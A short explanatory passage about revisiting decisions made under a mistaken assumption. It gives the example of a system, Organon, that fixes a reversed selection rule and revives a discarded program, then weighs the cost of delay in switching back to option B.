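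Finally, the team has to revisit the decisions it made while it believed A. On one task, Organon found that a reversed rule had been keeping its five weakest programs and discarding the strongest. After fixing the rule, it revived a discarded program, and the final winner descended from that program. If Organon had corrected the rule only for future programs, that program would have stayed discarded.

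The team has six weeks left. If it returns to B now, it can still earn a surplus of about $9,000, and each week of delay costs $1,500. It also needs to compare B with a new baseline instead of A's old score.
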